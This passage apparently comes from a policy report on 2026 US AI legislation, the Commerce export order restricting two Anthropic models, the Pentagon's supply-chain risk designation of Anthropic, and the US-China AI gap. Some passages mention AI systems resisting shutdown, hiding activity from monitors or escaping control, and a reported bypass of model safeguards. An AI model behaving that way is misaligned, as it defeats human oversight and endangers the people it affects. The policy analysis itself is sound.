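King & Spalding note that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. A developer that gave access on time could presumably release the model on day 21 with the tests unfinished. One that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day warning. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it about 0.2 percent of its daily revenue. A court could impose more, but a company in a hurry might choose to pay the minimum rather than wait for the tests.

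### Bills that would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period before release, and the government's main power is to issue emergency orders. The act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's table of contents had no section on emergency orders. Its definition of catastrophic risk covered a model that carried out a cyberattack on its own, but not one that helped a person build a cyber weapon. The July bill added both but dropped the draft's section on protecting whistleblowers, which is a pity, because employees may be the first to notice that a company has hidden a bad test result.

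The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after only a preliminary judgement that the danger is present or impending. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. A final order requires a full written finding and, where the department has published relevant test methods, a technical assessment that uses them. Both kinds of order also apply to later models that the developer trains largely on the banned model's answers, so the developer can't evade an order by distilling the model into a new one. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

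The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers would normally send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be responsible for all this. The title of the paper *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is a fair criticism. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines the post in one sentence, although the Under Secretary would write the rules, license the private verifiers and receive the incident reports.

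Each of the largest developers would choose and pay its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that auditors face. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits, even after a catastrophe, so victims could rarely recover anything from a careless verifier.

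The American AI Security Act would conflict with the FRONTIER Act as written, because a clause in the FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders the only federal remedy for imminent catastrophic risk. The clause binds even the President and exempts only laws that expressly refer to its section. On a literal reading, the NSA could hold back a model for a moderate risk but would lose that power if the risk became imminent. The sponsors of the two bills could fix this by agreeing to add one sentence.

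The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later still, after an incident. An incident is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, or any case in which the system resists a shutdown, hides what it is doing from those monitoring it, or otherwise escapes control. The company would have 15 days to report it, which is a long time for software that can attack a network in hours. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider gentler steps than a full shutdown, such as slowing the system down or moving its users to an older version, which could keep a hospital running while engineers investigate.

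*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, goes furthest. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The Act would halt other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

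The definition is a weak point. Some of today's models already outperform people on many kinds of test, so a court might find that they qualify, while their makers would point to ordinary tasks they still get wrong. The pause also has no end date, so a slow appointment or a budget dispute could prolong it for years. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the United States would seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without them, the ban would apply only to developers subject to American law.

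| | Trigger | Who reviews or decides | Time limit | Power to block | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | NSA | Up to 30 days | None | No penalty |
| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Developer may not release the model |
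| Secure AI Act | Release of a model with seriously dangerous abilities | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | None | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Yes | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed limit | Yes, after the incident | Up to $20 million a day |
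| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or advanced development during the pause | A new federal agency | Permanent ban; pause until the agency has rules | Yes | Development becomes illegal |

Other bills would affect models without requiring their review. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Crowell & Moring list two bills that would let victims of AI hacking sue those responsible. They also list Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

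### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose that on day 0 a developer finishes a model that can break into well-defended networks. The developer has run its own tests and wants to start selling the model.

Under the voluntary scheme, the developer asks the NSA whether the model is covered. If the answer takes five days and the government uses its full 30 days, trusted partners get the model on day 35. If partners then get three weeks to patch their systems, the public launch is on day 56. The developer could save the first five days by asking during development. The order also would not prevent it from ignoring the scheme and launching on day 0.

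Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA gets access on day 0 and may clear the model by day 30. If it extends the review and finds a serious problem on day 60, a three-week repair delays the release until day 81. If the NSA has not finished by day 60, the developer can release the model with the problem undiscovered.

The review period starts again with each substantial modification. A developer that makes four such changes a year could have a new version under review for 120 to 240 days of that year. Customers could keep using the old version in the meantime, which limits the disruption unless the modification fixes a security flaw. A sensible rule would allow developers to release urgent repairs at once, with review afterwards.

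Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can go on sale on day 0. Suppose that on day 10 the developer learns that the model has escaped a customer's control and attacked another company. The developer must report this by day 13. On day 14 the Secretary serves a provisional order, and the model has to come off the market.

The developer has until day 24 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule, so the ruling may come as late as day 54. A final order issued that day would last until day 144, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

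The developer can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. In this example, it would have lost 40 days of sales by then. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire on day 59 without making it final, no court could review it on non-constitutional grounds. That gives a lot of power to an official who might be wrong or might dislike the company. An early hearing before a judge would be a better safeguard, even if the order stayed in force until the judge ruled.

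The FRONTIER Act does not delay the release of a harmless model, whereas the American AI Security Act delays it by up to 60 days. That delay gives the NSA a chance to find a flaw before customers do. Which bill works better for a flawed model depends on whether the NSA's tests would reveal the flaw in time.

### Laws in the states and the European Union

Some frontier developers already have binding duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan treats Illinois's SB 315 as closely related.

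California and New York require disclosure but don't make developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. The states also lack access to the intelligence that makes federal testing worthwhile. Much of the FRONTIER Act would likewise require disclosure without approval. It would also prevent states from adding their own duties in these areas, a provision that is itself disputed.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider has to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to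 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single reporting violation would take 600 days to reach that sum. An American developer that sells in Europe must already do much of the testing and reporting that the American bills would require, so the bills would add less work than they appear to. However, the EU has no equivalent of the NSA's 30-day review, and a provider can release its model without waiting for the Commission.

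Britain also relies on cooperation. Levi and colleagues describe AISI's pre-release testing as voluntary but more firmly established than the American scheme.

### Speed and candour against coverage and enforcement

Supporters of voluntary review can point out that it needs no act of Congress. Trump's order gave officials 60 days to build the scheme. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. Once the first available verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. But the voluntary framework is still unpublished ten weeks after its deadline, which reduces its advantage in speed.

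A voluntary scheme is also easier to change. If models become dangerous in biology, the President can widen the benchmark by amending his order. He can narrow or abolish it just as quickly, so neither developers nor the public can rely on it for long.

The best argument for voluntary review is that it encourages developers to be candid with testers. A law can require a developer to hand over its model's weights, but it can't easily make an engineer mention that the model behaves strangely with one tool. If a bad result could keep the model off the market, the company's lawyers would have a reason to supply only what the law requires. Compulsory review might therefore cover more models but leave testers with a poorer understanding of each.

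This argument mainly concerns the power to block a release. Warner's bill would make access compulsory but the results advisory, so an honest developer would have little reason to hide anything. The developer might still worry about leaks, or about the NSA holding a full copy of its weights.

The Biden administration obtained promises of pre-release testing from leading developers in 2023, and CAISI has since completed dozens of voluntary evaluations. The big companies evidently will cooperate when it requires little of them. The most important case is a developer that expects a terrible result a week before a launch worth billions, and this record is little evidence of what that developer would do.

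Compulsory review would cover that developer and keep cooperative companies from losing customers to a rival that skipped the review. But a foreign laboratory could still publish its weights on a server abroad without asking the NSA, and a rule that starts at release doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. A penalty also works only if it costs more than compliance, and Warner's minimum fine probably does not.

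Compulsory access without a veto looks like the best starting point. Congress could take Warner's approach, add a larger penalty and a rule for unfinished tests, and use emergency orders for the rare developer that ignores a grave warning. The NSA would then have to persuade a Secretary that the danger was real before anyone could stop the release.

### The bills at the end of 2026

None of these bills has become law. When this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

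The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, also went to committee, and Lieu plans to keep pushing for it. The American AI Security Act reached the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees with less than eight weeks of the session left. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in both houses in September. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass this year in their current form.

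Warner may have a better chance next year, when he could become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee oversees the NSA, which would have to carry out the reviews he proposes.

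## Export orders, defence contracts and the limits of existing powers

While Congress was debating new powers over AI developers, the executive branch twice used existing ones against Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from defence work after it refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two newer models, reportedly because someone had found a way around Anthropic's own restrictions on them.

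### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish these letters and often follows them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because its licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to everyone in the world who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's employees in the United States.

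Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and have them find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

Even if the danger was serious, a nationality rule was poorly suited to it. Under the letter, an American criminal could still have used the same method, and a foreign spy could have signed up through an American front company, so the rule was most likely to stop foreigners who were honest about their nationality.

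The order led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone, because it could not reliably block only foreign persons. An online service doesn't normally know its users' citizenship. A network address gives a rough location, but a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Ohio counts as a foreign person and an American tourist in Paris does not. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so the developer may never deal with the person who typed them. If a service had 10 million users, a tenth of them foreign persons, a nationality check that caught 99 percent of those would still let 10,000 people use it without a licence.

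The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Any partner that had relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems had been without it for two weeks. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after sending it.

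Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step towards wider availability. No published rule required it to do so, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, which gave it a strong reason to agree.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter. One was the interim-control power in section 4817, although officials may have skipped the identification process it requires. The other was a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about such access. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*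 points out that the letter covered nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Both grounds require an export. An ordinary export means sending an item abroad. A "deemed export" occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. Copying Claude's weights to a server in Toronto would probably be an ordinary export, and giving them to the Canadian engineer in Ohio would probably be a deemed one. But when someone sends Claude a prompt, the model stays in its data centre, and the user receives an answer rather than the weights or any source code.

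Commerce's past guidance weighs against treating that answer as an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or code behind it, is not an export. The opinions were still on its website in June, and cloud companies have relied on them for years. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks that authority now, though legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

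Commerce would probably have replied that a chatbot reveals more of its technology than ordinary cloud software does, because rivals can distil some of its abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, and cutting off their access would protect the technology.

*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing chatbot answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every chatbot answer a controlled release.

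The distillation argument also depends on how many answers a customer collects. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer is 4 kilobytes, while the weights in the earlier data-centre example were 2 terabytes, or 500 million times as much. Distillation needs far less data than the weights contain, because it copies only some abilities, but it still needs many answers. A limit on bulk questioning by unknown customers would therefore have fitted the argument better than a ban that stopped a Canadian lawyer from asking even one question.

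The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that some individual answers could be controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. An answer that explained how to build a controlled weapon component might qualify, and the model would clearly have released it to the user. This is the most plausible route to regulating a model's answers to foreigners, but it would cover only dangerous answers. The letter restricted the models as a whole, including for harmless tasks such as help with spreadsheets, and did not name any controlled item that they could help produce.

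The Biden administration had taken a narrower approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have put model weights on the export control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. Thirteen months later, the administration tried to control access to two models by letter. The Biden rule would not have covered prompts either, but it would have given the government a clearer basis for preventing the weights from being transferred abroad.

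Free speech is a further difficulty. Export rules exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and sanctions law bars the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". *Harvard Law Review* traces both limits to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The software exemption seems a weak defence for Anthropic, which had sold access to the models but kept the weights. The models' answers have a stronger claim to protection because they are largely text that people want to read. However, the ban on controlling informational materials is in a different statute from the one Commerce used, so a court would probably have had to consider the constitutional question directly.

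No court ruled on Commerce's legal theory for the order. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's output counted as informational material. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing the model did "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had dropped its suit by 7 July because Commerce had already rescinded the order. Commerce could use the same theory again, and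 a judge would have to consider it from the beginning.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the wording of a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

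Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, given the consequences of a mistake. It argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company still allowed the government to use Claude for weapons development and offensive cyber operations.

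On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets agencies exclude a supplier from government systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

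Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. That helps when the army needs steel and the mills would rather sell to carmakers, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to change the terms. An order to waive the contractual limits would have required no work from Anthropic's engineers. Where Claude's training made it refuse a task, the government would have had to order the company to train a different model. That is a much bigger demand than filling military orders first, and Anthropic would surely have argued that the First Amendment protects it from having to write software to the government's specification. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

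Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, saw that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the country could not do without Anthropic and the other that the company was a saboteur. A state can depend on a system that also threatens it, but in that case the Pentagon would have needed a replacement before cutting Anthropic off.

Anthropic publicly refused the clause on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Formal notices arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that "we are very close here".

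### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon issued its designations under two similar laws that differ in a few important words. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
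| What the Secretary may do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Bar a supplier from agency contracts and from subcontracts for agency work |
| Notice | To congressional committees | To the supplier, in advance unless the need is urgent |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim under the first statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that once the Pentagon or its contractor installs a copy of Claude, the copy does not change, and Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch it off. Lin wrote that the government had backed away from its "backdoor" claim and had conceded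 that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's post condemning Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and in Michael's statement in a memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its hostility in the press. The government replied that it had acted only because Anthropic rejected the contract. But it had also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

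She also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the penalties took effect, and that Hegseth had no legal power to order a boycott by every military contractor. The Justice Department had already backed away from such a boycott, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

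A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that Claude had already refused work that government users requested. He added that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed. RedState identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

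The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word had a hostile meaning because it appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. The majority used the ordinary dictionary meaning, which is to arrange, operate or control. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the statute she applied requires an adversary.

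Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like the other two judges, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed over whether Anthropic fits the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

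A serious drawback of the majority's reading is that every leading developer could be a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and the definition treats this as manipulating the product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. The statute also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But an obvious alternative was to let the contract end and hire another supplier, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with. The designation was upheld anyway, so it's hard to think of a less intrusive measure that would have prevented it.

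The two courts also disagreed about facts. One of the refusals the government complained of involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a remark to a software vendor, and that Amodei had then confirmed the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit still thought these episodes gave the Pentagon reason to worry. The courts differed partly in how much they deferred to the Secretary, since a judge who asks whether his fear was reasonable needs less evidence than one who asks whether it was his real motive.

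On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of the failed negotiations, not because of Anthropic's opinions. This plausibly explains the refusal to use Claude in defence work. It explains Hegseth's wider boycott much less well, since a contractor's use of Claude to schedule civilian deliveries does not affect whether a military system works.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such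 requests, but Morse thinks the D.C. Circuit will probably rehear this case, and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

Until it does, National Law Review advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. They may have to find and report any use of Claude in their Pentagon work, and stop it if told to. Other federal agencies can still buy Anthropic's products.

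### Making a system safer and controlling its use

Oversight makes a system safer when it reduces the chance of an accident, a theft or a crime. Requiring developers to contain their models during testing does this whoever the customer is. The Pentagon instead wanted the right to decide what it did with a tool it had bought. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and, according to the company's undisputed account, said nothing about Claude being unsafe.

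The government has a good case on control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Commanders also could not plan around a supplier that might be unreachable when they needed its permission, and Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

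Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. If a model handles 20,000 requests during an operation and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, it will refuse 20, any of which could come at a bad moment. A soldier waiting for a map is delayed whether the refusal comes from a software bug or a moral principle. The Pentagon can reduce this risk without declaring the supplier a danger. It already tests each new version of Claude before approving it, so it could set a maximum refusal rate and reject any version that exceeds it. A second supplier would cover failures that the tests missed.

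At the May hearing, Katsas raised the harder problem that a model that passes today's tests will be out of date within months, leaving the military dependent on a successor that Anthropic has yet to train. Contracts can require the same tests for each successor but can't guarantee the company will still want to supply one.

Surveillance is different because the people at risk don't sign the contract. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" protects them adequately if the law does, and Anthropic argued that the law doesn't. If Anthropic was right, Congress should change the law so that the same limit applies to every supplier. A private contract is a fragile protection because the Pentagon could presumably have bought what it wanted from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

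The Pentagon's approach could also make other models less safe. In October, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also worried about losing access to advanced models while competing with China. Anthropic lost its defence work in March because of its strong restrictions, then lost two products in June because of a reported way around its safeguards, so other developers could draw conflicting lessons from the year.

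### Where public ownership would fall

Public ownership would settle who controls a model's use by making the government both supplier and customer. Owning a single copy of Claude would have changed little for the Pentagon, because the military or its contractors already held the copies they used and Anthropic could not interfere with them. The Pentagon lacked only the contractual right to use those copies as it liked and, for some tasks, a model trained to comply.

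The government could get both by training its own model for military and intelligence work. This seems the most defensible form of public ownership, because every user would be an official and no private customers would be cut off. The government would still have to find the chips and engineers, and do so again each time a model went out of date. Hiring a company to build a model to order would be easier, if one were willing.

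Taking over an existing developer would be far more drastic. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize the takeover of an AI developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation, and the leading developers are among the most valuable companies in the world. Many of their researchers could also resign.

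Public ownership would not by itself make AI systems safer, and it would remove a check on the government. Lin's ruling came about because a private company was able to refuse a demand, explain its reasons in public and sue. An agency that trained its own surveillance model would have no outside supplier to object, and the public might never learn what the model was for. Congress would need to replace that check, for example with an inspector who could examine the model's uses and report to members with security clearances.

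### Speed, secrecy and the courts

Both actions were fast, which is sometimes an advantage. If criminals are already bypassing a model's safeguards, a six-month public rulemaking would come too late to stop them. Officials may also have information they can't publish. Naming the foreign agency that has been misusing a model could reveal how American intelligence found out, and describing how its safeguards were bypassed would teach others to do the same.

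These reasons justify keeping some evidence secret for a while, but not leaving everyone to guess what the rule is or why it applies to one company. Just Security suggested that Commerce could have disclosed the general nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and whether other models had the same weakness. None of that would have required releasing the exploit.

Notice to the company raises a similar problem. The statute that the D.C. Circuit applied lets the Secretary delay notice when the need is urgent, and the court accepted the claim of urgency because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* adds that the majority considered the procedural failings harmless, since an earlier hearing would not have changed the Secretary's mind. That is a strange test of fairness, because companies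 have the fewest rights when officials have already made up their minds. The Pentagon was also willing to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it could probably have taken a week to hear from the company first.

Courts help only if they can act while an order is still in force. Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. An equally quick ruling in Legion's case would have come on 10 July, ten days after Commerce withdrew its order. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. It issued its final decision 206 days after Hegseth made the designation.

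Export orders are especially hard to challenge. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue a federal agency for acting unreasonably. Challengers can mainly argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company that receives an order may not want to sue, because the same officials decide whether it gets a licence.

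Retaliation is difficult to prove in court. Anthropic won on that point in California largely because the president and the Secretary of War had expressed their anger on social media. A more discreet official could have sent the same designation with a dry explanation, leaving a judge little evidence of retaliation. Some observers suspected that Commerce had singled Anthropic out in the June letter because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, but nothing in the public record proves it.

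Congress could keep the speed of these powers and remove much of the danger. It could let an official restrict a model at once, but only for about two weeks unless a judge approved an extension after seeing the classified evidence in private. The official would have to describe the dangerous ability in general terms and explain in writing why the order did not cover comparable models from other companies. Customers as well as the developer should be able to challenge the order, because the June court challenge came from a customer. A separate law could confine supply-chain designations to sabotage, espionage and hidden functions, and leave ordinary disagreements over contract terms to contract law. The Pentagon could still buy its models from another supplier.

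## How far behind Chinese laboratories are and how China governs them

Opponents of new powers over AI developers argue that such powers would help Chinese laboratories catch up. This assumes that the American lead is small enough to lose and that Chinese laboratories have no comparable rules. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to nine months. China does regulate AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States, but its rules apply mostly to services offered to the public and place few limits on research.

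### Measuring the lead

Three organisations have published estimates in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's institute compared the same two Chinese models with American ones on hacking alone, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

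| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best American and best Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best closed and best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
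| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best open-weight models have recently been Chinese, but some Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and an American company could release a strong open-weight model at any time.

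Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure the lead. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. Counting from the American model just below it gives a lead of nine months, and counting from the one just above it gives three. A straight line through the American scores reaches 145 in April, giving a lead of six months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the fitted line because the first method overestimates the gap and the second underestimates it.

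The gap can also look larger in points than in months. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are eight points behind closed ones on average in 2026, and that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would correspond to about seven months rather than four. Both figures can be right, because the gap in points grows as soon as an American company releases a much better model, while the gap in months is still counted from the older model that the open one has matched.

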